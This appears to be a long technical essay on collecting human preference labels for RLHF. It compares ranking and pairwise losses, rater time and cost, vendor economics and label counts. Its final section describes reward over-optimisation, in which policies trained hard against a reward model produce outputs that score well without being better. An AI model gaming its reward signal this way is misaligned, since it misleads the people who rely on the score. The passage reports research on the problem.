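Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed both ways of training on rankings. They simplified the reward model to a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features, such as the numbers a language model computes just before its last layer, so training only has to estimate the weights. They also assumed that raters' rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly.

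Under these assumptions, both the full Plackett-Luce loss and the split-pair loss converge to the right weights as data accumulates. For a fixed ranking length, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of rankings, so halving the error takes four times as many rankings. With enough data, the full loss is more efficient because it uses the true probability of the ranking. In the researchers' simulations, with three features and 10 to 500 rankings, the full loss did better with rankings of four, and its lead was larger with rankings of nine.

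The theory is less helpful when data is limited. The guarantee for the full loss contains a factor of $K^4$ under the square root, so the error bound grows with the square of the ranking length, weakening the guarantee for longer rankings. Zhu and colleagues think their bound is too loose.

They also proved that more labels don't always produce a good policy. In a constructed example with four possible responses, a policy that picks the response with the highest learned score performs badly on average no matter how many labels there are, because the data covers some responses too thinly. The remedy is to lower the scores of poorly covered responses, which is also a reason to penalize the policy for drifting away from the starting model. Rankings have the same weakness as pairs, so collecting longer rankings doesn't make up for failing to cover the right responses.

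Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, gave what they believe is the first proof that longer rankings help in reinforcement learning from preferences. They point out that earlier guarantees in this field stayed the same or got worse as rankings grew, even though a ranking plainly contains more information than a pair. Their algorithm chooses which responses to show by how uncertain the reward model is about them. After $T$ rankings of $K$ responses, the guaranteed gap between the resulting policy and the best possible one is roughly

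$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{TK}}$$

Here $TK$ is the total number of responses shown to raters. One ranking of eight therefore improves the guarantee only as much as four separate pairs, which also contain eight responses, even though the ranking contains 28 pairs. The ranking may be worth more than this, since the paper's lower bound on the error, $d/(K\sqrt{T})$, allows a value of up to 16 pairs. Both figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors, so they are rough.

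Showing raters larger sets instead of pairs helps much only if they put several items in order. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) studied how many questions it takes to rank a collection of items when answers follow the Plackett-Luce model. If raters name only the winner of each set, the number of questions grows at the same rate for large sets as for pairs. If they order the top $m$ items in each set, the number falls by a factor of about $m$. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, found the same saving for the simpler task of finding one item close to the best.

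The Fisher information calculation helps explain why. Choosing the best of $k$ similar items provides $1 - 1/k$ units of information, always less than twice the $1/2$ unit from a pair. When the items are nearly tied, the winner is largely a matter of luck, however many items there are.

Theoretical work has not settled which loss to use. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, the full Plackett-Luce loss worked better than splitting rankings into pairs, but Lee and colleagues found the opposite in their experiments. Splitting also reduced the computation they needed to choose which responses to show, because the algorithm no longer had to average over all possible rankings.

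### Information per minute

A ranking also takes longer than a pair, so it is fairer to compare the information each provides per minute of a rater's time. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An error-free answer provides at most as many bits as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers. Comparing a pair has two possible answers and provides at most 1 bit, while choosing the best of four has four and provides at most 2 bits. A full ranking of four has 24 possible answers and provides at most $\log_2 24$, or about 4.6 bits.

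Suppose a rater needs 60 seconds to read the prompt, 40 to read each response, and 10 to make each comparison (these times are invented). A pair takes 60 + 80 + 10 = 150 seconds. Picking the best of four responses takes three comparisons, and sorting all four takes up to five.

| Task | Time | Bits at most | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 150 s | 1 | 0.40 |
| Best of four | 250 s | 2 | 0.48 |
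| Full ranking of four | 270 s | 4.6 | 1.02 |
| Full ranking of four, with rereading | 590 s | 4.6 | 0.47 |

In the third row, the rater remembers every response after one reading, and the ranking provides two and a half times as much information per minute as the pair. In the last row, the rater has to reread both responses for four of the five comparisons, which adds 320 seconds and removes most of that advantage.

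Measuring in bits favors rankings because it assumes error-free answers. When answers are noisy and the responses are of similar quality, counting the ranking as 3.8 pairs is more realistic. If the ranking takes 270 seconds, it then yields the equivalent of 0.85 pairwise answers per minute, about twice the 0.40 from separate pairs. If it takes 590 seconds, it yields 0.39, which is no advantage. Whether a team should collect rankings may therefore depend on how often its raters have to reread the responses, which is easy to measure in a pilot.

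An experiment in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) is consistent with the calculation in bits. It used 25 questions, each offering three or five options, to learn reward functions for a driving simulator and a lunar lander. Learning from full rankings was significantly faster than learning only from the preferred option. Ranking three options worked as well as choosing the best of five. The two answers carry similar amounts of information, up to 2.6 bits for the ranking and 2.3 for the choice, but the rater looks at two fewer options when ranking.

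### Building a ranking from pairwise questions

A rater can rank outputs without seeing them all at once. Software can show the rater two outputs at a time and assemble the ranking from the answers. Each comparison stays simple, and the rater can skip pairs whose order follows from earlier answers.

*Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced SeqRank, which reuses one segment from earlier questions in each new question. In one version, the rater compares each new segment with the one just before it. If A beats B and B beats C, the software adds the label that A beats C. If B loses to both A and C, the order of A and C remains unknown. This version yields an average of 1.39 labeled pairs per answer. In the other version, the rater compares each new segment with the best one so far. If the new segment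 wins, the software also labels it as better than every segment the previous best had beaten, which raises the average to about two pairs per answer.

The second version raised average reward by 29% on simulated movement tasks and the success rate by 25% on simulated arm tasks, compared with separate pairs. The researchers also report better results with real human feedback and on a physical robot arm that placed blocks. The deduced labels depend on the original answers, as in any ranking, but the researchers proved that the reward model still converges.

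LiRE, from Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, goes further and builds a complete ranking. It inserts each new segment into a sorted list by binary search:

1. The rater compares the new segment with one from the middle of the list.
2. If the new segment is better, the search continues in the upper half. If it is worse, the search continues in the lower half. If the two are equal, they share a place.
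3. The search halves the remaining part of the list again and again until it finds the right place.

Ranking $M$ segments takes about $M \log M$ comparisons. For 16 segments, the rater makes at most 49 comparisons, and the software infers the order of all 120 pairs from the ranking.

This could also help with the rereading problem. In the illustrative example, sorting four responses this way takes at most five pairwise questions. Even if the rater rereads both responses for every question, sorting takes at most 60 + 5 × 90 = 510 seconds, which gives 0.54 bits per minute. That is a higher rate than ranking with rereading, but much lower than ranking from memory.

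The price is variety. Across simulated arm tasks with a budget of 500 answers, the three approaches compare as follows:

| | Separate pairs | SeqRank | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different segments shown | 1,000 | about 500 | about 240 |
| Pairs available for training | 500 | about 1,100 | about 5,700 |

The loss of variety did little harm in these tests. LiRE normally starts a new list after every 100 answers to bring in more segments. Putting all 500 answers into one list raised the success rate from 67% to 78% on a button-pressing task and from 96% to 99% on a lever-pulling task. But each test involved one robot doing one task. A chatbot would need a separate list for each prompt, so long lists would cover fewer prompts.

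The headline results are large. With 500 answers from a program that knew the true reward, LiRE succeeded on a box-closing task 52% of the time, compared with 10% for separate pairs. But Choi and colleagues also changed the preference formula. They replaced $e^{r}$ in the Bradley-Terry model with the score itself, so that the probability of preferring A became $r_A/(r_A + r_B)$. Testing the two changes separately gave these success rates:

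| Task | Pairs, usual formula | Lists, usual formula | Pairs, new formula | Lists, new formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a box | 10% | 23% | 11% | 52% |
| Turn a dial | 50% | 66% | 77% | 79% |
| Pull a lever | 51% | 58% | 70% | 96% |

Lists helped under both formulas, by between 2 and 40 percentage points. On the dial task, nearly all the improvement came from the formula. The results varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 18 points for the best box-closing result. On a sweeping task, LiRE did slightly worse than separate pairs.

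A small test with human answers supports the same conclusion. One of the researchers answered 200 questions for each method on a button-pressing task. With the usual formula, the success rate was 38% for separate pairs, 41% for SeqRank and 78% for LiRE. With the new formula, the rates were 43%, 74% and 91%. Because all the answers came from one person who knew the project well, the results are weak evidence of how the methods would perform with hired raters.

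In LiRE, each question depends on the previous answer, so a team can't hand out all the questions for one list at once, as it can with separate pairs. LiRE also assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. A rater might break this rule by preferring A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity, and C to A for brevity. Binary search would never reveal the conflict, because it skips comparisons whose results follow from earlier answers. Separate pairs that happen to overlap could reveal it, but a reward model that gives each output a single score couldn't represent it.

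On the lever task, LiRE with a random 30% of its answers reversed still beat separate pairs with no errors when both used the new formula. Choi and colleagues also tried the full Plackett-Luce loss on their lists, but splitting the lists into pairs worked better in most cases, as it did for Lee and colleagues.

### Rankings from a machine judge

A machine that ranks outputs doesn't get tired, so it can help show what rankings add apart from any effect on human effort. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can interpret images, as the judge. It looked at still pictures of a simulated robot arm and ranked three, four or five of them by progress on a task. In each round of training, the judge answered four questions, whether about pairs or longer rankings. The success rates below are averages over five training runs:

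| Labels used for training | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Pairs, with a written analysis first | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Rankings of four, Plackett-Luce loss | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of four, split into pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rankings of five, Plackett-Luce loss | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rankings of five, split into pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |
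| True reward, no judge | 86% | 100% | 88% |

A ranking of four contains six pairs, but using rankings instead of single pairs made no consistent difference to the results. Pairs worked best for opening the drawer, and rankings of four worked somewhat better for the other two tasks. Success rates varied far more between individual runs than between methods. With pairs, the five door-closing runs succeeded 0%, 0%, 20%, 75% and 100% of the time.

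The paper's abstract emphasises that at least one length of ranking was competitive on every task. This favours rankings, because the best of three lengths was chosen after seeing the results, while pairs come in only one length. It was also hard to tell which of the two losses performed better. The largest gap, 26% against 7% for rankings of five on the button task, was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

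Katkuri and colleagues then tested whether one ranking could replace several pairs. On the drawer task, they asked the judge for a single ranking of three pictures per round, which took 182 calls to the model instead of 728. The success rate was 49% with the Plackett-Luce loss and 55% with split pairs, compared with 89% for four separate pairs per round. Some loss was expected, because by the exchange rate for near-ties, 182 rankings of three are worth only about 425 pairs. On this task, the choice of pictures mattered more than the number ranked at once. In a smaller test with three runs, choosing pictures from different stages of the task raised the success rate of single rankings from 27% to 93%.

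## What one comparison costs

Information per minute matters because somebody has to pay for the minutes. The price of a comparison starts with how long a rater takes and how much the rater earns per hour. Buyers also pay for second opinions, for judgements that fail quality checks, for the time raters spend on instructions, and usually for a vendor that recruits and manages the raters. Together these give

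$$\text{price per pair} = \frac{n\,w\,t\,(1+h)}{3600\,(1-q)(1-m)} + \frac{F}{N}$$

where

- $t$ is the number of seconds one rater takes to judge a pair
- $w$ is the rater's hourly pay
- $n$ is the number of raters who judge each pair
- $h$ is paid time on instructions and training, as a fraction of judging time
- $q$ is the share of judgements that the buyer pays for and then rejects
- $m$ is the vendor's share of the bill
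- $F$ is the buyer's own fixed cost, such as writing the instructions
- $N$ is the number of pairs in the project.

The first term is a product, so doubling the judging time, the pay or the number of raters doubles it. Rejecting 5% of the work raises it by only about 5%. The fixed cost matters mainly in small projects. If a team spends $50,000 of its own staff's time on instructions and checking, that adds $10 a pair over 5,000 pairs but only 50 cents a pair over 100,000.

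### Under a cent in 2017

Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of their labels in a footnote. About 5,000 labels took five hours of human work, or 3.6 seconds each. At the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, that comes to about $36, or 0.7 cents a label. The computing for an Atari run cost about $25, since a run took about a day on a machine with 16 processors and one graphics chip that rented for around $700 a month.

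"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" concluded that reducing the number of labels further already had diminishing returns. Halving the number would have saved $18 of the $61 spent on labels and compute, or about 30%. The $36 label cost is an estimate that counts only the raters' time at minimum wage, not a record of what the contractors earned. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, each comparison would cost only about seven cents.

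### Seven minutes for a hard comparison

Chatbot responses take much longer to judge than a two-second clip. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed raters as they compared pairs of long responses to deliberately difficult questions about a document, such as a news article or a research paper. Just choosing between the two responses took 419 seconds on average, after the researchers dropped extreme times to reduce the effect of breaks.

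At an illustrative $30 an hour, one such judgement costs

$$\frac{419}{3600} \times \$30 \approx \$3.49$$

That is about 480 times the 2017 price, because the judgement takes 116 times as long and the assumed pay is about four times as high.

Reading accounts for much of the time. At 240 words a minute, a person could read about 1,700 words in 419 seconds, with no time left to think. Choosing was also hard, because one response is rarely better in every way. When several raters judged the same 100 items, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

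Ordinary chat comparisons can be much quicker. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people each made 100 judgements on helpfulness questions and another 100 on harmlessness. Each judgement took 56 to 57 seconds on average, not counting idle pauses of more than 30 seconds. At $30 an hour, that is about 48 cents. Afterwards, they explained their reasoning aloud, which took another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes per item. A team that wants a spoken explanation with every choice would therefore pay about six times as much for the rater's time.

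Comparisons can also be cheaper than scores, but not always. The team that built *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand emotion, estimated from pilot timings that a pairwise judgement cost about 60% as much as a full scoring session, because raters did not have to keep an absolute scale in mind. The project used 35,639 comparisons instead of roughly 33,540 scoring sessions, so its total cost was about 64% of what scoring would have cost.

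*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that comparing was not significantly faster than scoring when eight people judged how well captions matched images. They took about ten seconds to give a score, much of it spent reading, and had roughly twice as much to read for a comparison. Comparing saves money when raters spend longer deciding than reading, which is less likely when a chatbot response is long and has an obvious flaw.

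### Why longer outputs cost more

The fixed overhead that Christiano and colleagues noticed in judging video clips can be written simply as

$$t = a + bL$$

where $L$ is the clip's length, $a$ is the time it takes to get oriented, and $b$ is the extra time for each second of clip. Neighbouring frames look alike, and one answer about a whole clip does not identify the moment that decided it, which helps explain why longer clips taught the reward model more per clip but less per frame.

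Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose getting oriented takes two seconds, each second of clip adds one more, and the amount the reward model learns grows with the square root of the clip's length:

| Clip length | Rater's time | Learned per clip | Learned per second of clip | Learned per second of rater's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 2.5 s | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.28 |
| 2 s | 4 s | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
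| 10 s | 12 s | 3.16 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

With the half-second clip, the rater spends most of the time getting oriented, and with the ten-second clip, the rater spends too long watching repetitive footage. Under the square-root assumption, the best length is $a/b$, which is two seconds here. At that length, the rater spends as long watching as getting oriented. The real curve could have a different shape, but the same trade-off would apply.

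Christiano and colleagues found that raters on their robotics tasks took hardly any longer to compare short clips than single frames, but matching the results from clips would have required significantly more comparisons of single frames. In Atari games, longer clips were often easier to judge because they gave more context.

A team that trains a chatbot has less freedom to choose the length of what raters compare. A rater can't judge a proof from its middle third, and one who reads only part of a legal memo may miss the paragraph that cites the wrong statute. Harder material also raises hourly pay, because fewer people can judge it, and if those people often disagree, the team may need several of them for each pair.

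### Videos, research reports and professional work

Some recent projects have asked people to compare outputs that take much longer to judge. These projects used the comparisons to evaluate AI systems, but a rater would have to do the same reading and watching to produce a training label.

*Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (2026) describes a contest between AI systems that teach. In May 2026, 59 people recruited through the crowdwork site Prolific made 246 comparisons between pairs of videos. They could not answer until both videos had played in full and they had written a short reason. Each person spent about 70 minutes at roughly £7 an hour, or 17 minutes and £1.96 per comparison. This is cheaper than the $3.49 comparison of long responses, despite taking more than twice as long, because the assumed pay for the text comparison is much higher.

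Expert readers cost more. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five specialists, four with doctorates, to rank reports that AI research tools had written to answer scientific questions. Ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes, which cost $23 to $26 at the average pay of $31 an hour. Using the previous section's conversion for near-ties, a ranking of three is worth about 2.3 separate pairwise answers, so each pairwise answer costs $10 to $11. The experts agreed with each other only 55% of the time.

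Comparisons took longer still in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Experienced professionals compared work such as spreadsheets, slide decks and legal documents without being told which came from a person and which from an AI model. Grading a comparison took an expert more than an hour, and doing one of the tasks took seven hours on average. Before joining, the professionals had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz.

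The researchers took three outputs per task from each model and had three people grade each output. With 220 tasks, that makes 1,980 comparisons per model. If each comparison took a separate hour and graders were paid an illustrative $100 an hour, grading one model would cost about $198,000. The real figure may be lower, since graders sometimes ranked several pieces of work at once. Two experts agreed 71% of the time.

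| What raters judged | Time | Hourly pay | Wages for one judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clips of 1–2 seconds (Christiano and colleagues) | 3.6 s | $7.25, minimum wage | $0.007 |
| Chatbot responses (*PERSONAJUDGE*) | 57 s | $30, illustrative | $0.48 |
| Two long responses about a document (CH-Wang and colleagues) | 7 min | $30, illustrative | $3.49 |
| Two teaching videos (*Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge*) | 17 min | £7, actual | £1.96 |
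| Three research reports (Hwang, Naik and colleagues) | 45–50 min | $31, actual | $23–26 |
| Professional work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | over 1 h | $100, illustrative | over $100 |

None of these studies timed people comparing code or long agent runs. If a reviewer paid $60 an hour needed 20 minutes to follow each of two coding agents' work, one judgement would cost $40. Running the code might settle some comparisons sooner, but checking whether it is easy to maintain would still take time.

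### From wages to the full bill

Only a few published sources give usable values for the other parts of the formula. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), a study in which people labelled material for harm, the median session lasted 43.8 minutes, and participants spent a median of 7.9 minutes on things other than labelling. That adds about 22% to the labelling time. In a version that also drew on participants' own experience, the overhead rose to 18.6 minutes. Most of this time is fixed per person, so the overhead per item falls as each person labels more items.

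The *E³mo-Bench* team rejected 17 of 400 items, or 4.25%, in a quality check. Revenue figures for Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires professionals to produce training data, can be used to estimate the vendor's share. Contractors receive about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. That leaves about one-third for the company's other costs and profit.

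These values come from unrelated projects, so the total is only a rough guide. For the seven-minute comparison at $30 an hour, with three raters per pair:

| Step | Running price per pair |
|---|---|
| One rater's judging time | $3.49 |
| Three raters | $10.48 |
| Instructions and other paid time, 22% | $12.78 |
| Replacing rejected judgements, 4.25% | $13.35 |
| Vendor's share, one-third of the bill | $20.02 |

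The buyer pays almost six times one rater's wages. Using one rater instead of three would cut the price to $6.67, while eliminating all rejected work would save only 85 cents. For a 57-second chat comparison with a single rater, the same assumptions give a price of about 91 cents.

### How a team buys labels

Few companies publish the terms on which they buy preference labels. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes a typical contract from a buyer's point of view. A smaller one costs about $500,000 and lasts six weeks:

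1. The buyer finds a vendor and settles the contract.
2. The two sides agree on detailed instructions, including priorities and awkward cases.
3. The vendor delivers labels in weekly batches. Buyer and vendor use the first weeks to correct misunderstandings, and the buyer expects to throw out a larger share of these early labels.
4. By the fourth or fifth week, the buyer hopes to see the new data improve the model.

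At $20 a pair, $500,000 buys 25,000 pairs, or about 4,200 a week. If the first two batches are too poor to use, 16,700 pairs remain and the effective price rises to $30 a pair. At 91 cents a pair, the same money would buy about 550,000 short chat comparisons. It is therefore hard to estimate the number of labels from the size of a contract without knowing what raters had to read.

The formula leaves out the risk that scheduling problems will waste labels. Labels lose value as the model changes, so a team can't stockpile many of them. Vendors also book specialists in areas such as math and coding weeks ahead, so a buyer can't easily postpone a delivery when training runs late. An inexperienced team may spend the last weeks of its contract buying comparisons of outputs from a model it no longer trusts. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of this data probably never contributes to a finished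 model.

Good vendors have had more demand than they can meet, and Lambert writes that they favour buyers with large budgets or famous names. Some vendors discount the first batches to win a customer. Others have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Standard contracts often forbid the buyer from releasing the results publicly. These are one practitioner's observations from a period of very fast growth, and Lambert expects the process to become much more automated.

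### What raters earn

Pay varies so widely that a single market rate for a label would be misleading. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, the front page of the vacancy tracker AITraining.jobs, showed a median advertised rate of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, with typical pay between $35 and $150. These figures cover 12 kinds of work, including transcription, writing, and judging AI outputs. The same site's *AI Training Coding Jobs* gave a median of $60 an hour for coding and software evaluation.

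Pay can depend as much on the platform as on the skill. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median rates that platforms advertise for similar work. For law, medicine and finance jobs open to US residents, the median ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. For a typical kind of work, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. Some of the difference is due to broad categories, since a surgeon and a bookkeeper both count as experts in "Law, Medicine & Finance".

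The most specialised people can earn more than these medians. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour to teach and grade models. At the low end, AITraining.jobs' *AI Video Evaluator* lists a job at the platform micro1 paying $12 to $15 an hour, open to people in most countries. One rater's wages for the seven-minute comparison would be $1.40 at $12 an hour, $5.82 at $50 and $46.56 at $400.

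Advertised rates overstate what many people take home, because the work is irregular. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature about people who train AI models, describes Katya, a writer who took a job through Mercor after AI had automated much content marketing work. The job required an interview with an AI system, a background check and monitoring software. The project stopped two days after Katya started, and a few days later a manager announced that it was over. The next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the training call. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes similar insecurity among highly qualified workers on projects that pay $150 an hour or more.

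Lower pay makes labels cheaper, even if more of the work is unusable. A buyer who pays half as much per hour would have to reject half the judgements before the saving disappeared, assuming the better-paid raters made no mistakes. Errors that pass the quality checks are more dangerous because they end up in the training data. These pay figures don't show whether lower-paid raters make more of those errors, and well-paid experts can make them too when they hurry.

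### What the market's revenue covers

Mercor's revenue suggests how fast this business has grown. According to 茄子's summary, the company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier and more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that came from companies that build foundation models. By June, revenue had reached an annual rate of $2 billion.

Paying two-thirds of that to contractors would mean about $3.7 million a day. This is close to the more than $4 million a day that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times story in The Star. The average is around $133 per person per day, or less than three hours' work at the median rate of $50 an hour, so many of them probably work part-time.

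Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was about 27% last year and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company expects 46% next year and 56% in 2030. If the margin reached 56% while direct costs per label, including contractor pay, stayed the same, the price of a label would rise by about 50%, because those costs would fall from 67% of the price to 44%. Mercor could also raise its margin by automating some of the work or selling different products, so labels won't necessarily become more expensive.

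Only part of this revenue comes from preference labels. On Katya's first project, several hundred people wrote questions users might ask, ideal answers, and the criteria an ideal answer should meet. Each task took hours. On the second project, people graded real conversations for qualities such as tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. Neither project required a choice between two responses. Mercor also sells evaluations of finished models, and in July 2026 it announced the purchase of Deeptune, a company that builds simulated software environments where AI models can practise.

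Dividing $614 million by the price of a comparison would therefore greatly overstate the number of comparisons. An estimate based on vendor revenue could also be too low, because it omits some preferences that AI companies collect from their own staff and users.

### Human data against computing

In 2017, the labels for one Atari run cost somewhat more than the computing. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, argue that the same is now true of leading language models. They found that the combined estimated 2024 revenue of labelling companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor was about 3.1 times the computing cost of training six models from that year, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

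This compares an entire industry's sales with the cost of a few training runs. The labelling companies had other customers and sold many kinds of data. Zhu and Kang state that their computing figure counts only the marginal cost of the final runs, so it leaves out earlier experiments and data-centre construction. Their result suggests that human data is expensive compared with the final run, but it does not show that a typical AI company spends more on people than on computing.

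They also give two examples of individual models. MiniMax-M1 cost about $500,000 in computing and trained on around 140,000 samples. At an assumed $100 each, having people produce those samples would cost $14 million, 28 times the computing cost. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, 600 examples at the same price would cost $60,000, compared with $360 for computing. The $14 million and $60,000 are estimates of what human work would have cost, not what the developers paid. The assumed $100 is also far more than the 91 cents for a short chat comparison. At that lower price, 140,000 comparisons would cost about $127,000, roughly a quarter of MiniMax-M1's computing bill.

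Leading AI companies each spend roughly $1 billion a year on human data, according to a TIME investigation cited in Lu's *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (2025). Lu writes for a recruiting business, so the figure warrants some caution. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* reports that OpenAI expected to spend more than $9 billion on training in 2025. If TIME's figure applied to OpenAI, human data would come to about one-ninth of that.

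Two other reports suggest that human data is the smaller expense. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), citing the Financial Times, puts OpenAI's 2025 research and development spending at roughly $19 billion. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* mentions a forecast of $500 million for one year's training data. That would be about 6% of a $9 billion training budget, and the forecast may include data that no rater produced.

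Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimate what it would cost to pay people to write all the text that language models learn from, and argue that this should be the largest expense in building a model. Their estimate covers the trillions of words used before any preference training, most of which AI companies did not pay for. Their argument is about what writers deserve and has little bearing on the price of a preference label.

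Spending on human data could still catch up with spending on computing. In *A Stargate for Data*, the blogger willdepue predicts that AI companies will spend more than $100 billion a year on data of all kinds by 2030, as they run out of free text and hire more experts to create training tasks. That is about 36 times the $2.8 billion in annualized revenue that Mercor expects to reach by the end of 2026.

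## How many labels are needed and how disagreement raises the number

Published projects on language models have used from 5,000 to more than a million preference labels. Much of that variation comes from how difficult the task is and how strongly training will optimize the policy. Disagreement between raters raises the number further, because the reward model learns less from a label that another rater might have reversed.

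### From 5,000 labels to more than a million

| Project | Year | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, style of story continuations | 2019 | 5,000 choices of the best of four |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 2019 | 60,000 choices of the best of four |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | 64,832 pairs of summaries |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | Rankings of four to nine responses to about 33,000 prompts |
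| Bai and colleagues | 2022 | About 162,000 pairs |
| *Llama 2* | 2023 | 1,418,091 pairs |
| Wang and colleagues | 2025 | 40,476 pairs, with three to five raters each |

People made every judgement in the table, but the units differ. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements per pair that agreed most, so their 40,476 pairs represent more than 121,000 judgements.

Larger totals usually include labels that didn't come from a project's own raters. *Llama 2* lists 2.9 million comparisons, and Meta's raters supplied just under half of them. More than a million of the others came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where readers' votes take the place of paid judgements. UltraFeedback and Nectar, two well-known datasets from 2023, contain GPT-4's preferences, as Wang and colleagues point out, so their size doesn't show how much human judgement a project needs.

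It is hard to tell how the number of labels has changed since Llama 2. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an explanation of how the data were collected. The largest recent human datasets released for language models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, which includes the 40,476 pairs above. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how they divide labeling between people and AI models.

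### What more labels buy

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, then checked how often each one predicted a rater's choice on new pairs. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so the three doublings from 8,000 to 64,000 added about 3.3 points and took 56,000 extra labels. If the trend continued, the next 3.3 points would take 448,000 more labels, or about $400,000 at 91 cents each. Doubling the reward model's size added about 1.8 points, so a larger model might be a cheaper way to get the same gain.

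Bai and colleagues found that accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of labels doubled. Meta's reward models were still improving when the company had used all its data, and the *Llama 2* report takes this as a sign that more labels would help.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compared four other datasets, with 30,000 to 200,000 examples each, and found that the benefit of doubling the data depended on the dataset and was smaller for larger reward models. On RewardBench, a broader test of reward models, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. Extra labels may therefore improve a reward model's accuracy on one kind of pair without improving it in general.

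Higher accuracy is useful only if it leads to a better policy. On two style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues trained policies with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 labels and found little difference between them. Raters preferred the 20,000-label policy to the 5,000-label one only 52% of the time for cheerful writing and 53% for vivid description. Performance got worse only below 5,000 labels. GPT-2 could probably already recognise cheerful prose, so the labels only had to specify cheerfulness as the goal.

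Summaries needed more labels, but the results were erratic. Here is how often raters preferred the policy trained with 60,000 labels:

| Opponent | Summaries of Reddit posts | Summaries of news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with 30,000 labels | 40% | 62% |
| Policy trained with 15,000 labels | 79% | 47% |

It's unlikely that 60,000 labels are really worse than 30,000 for Reddit posts but better for news. Each figure comes from 1,024 articles with three raters per article, so chance in the judging explains little of the difference. The more likely cause is that training runs with identical settings can turn out quite differently, and human labels are too expensive for every run to be repeated several times.

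### Labels as protection against over-optimisation

Reward models also need labels because training a policy against them exploits their mistakes. A policy that maximises an imperfect score will at first produce better outputs, then outputs that score well without being better, a problem researchers call over-optimisation.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies to maximize one reward model's score, each more heavily than the last, and asked people to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse while the predicted score kept rising. Eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

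Measuring the effect of the number of labels would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these. They then optimised against a small model's score and tracked the gold score.

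One way to optimise is to generate $n$ responses and keep the one that the small model scores highest. For this method, the gold score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the starting model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gains, and $\beta$ describes how quickly over-optimisation eats into them. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the $d$ inside the brackets.

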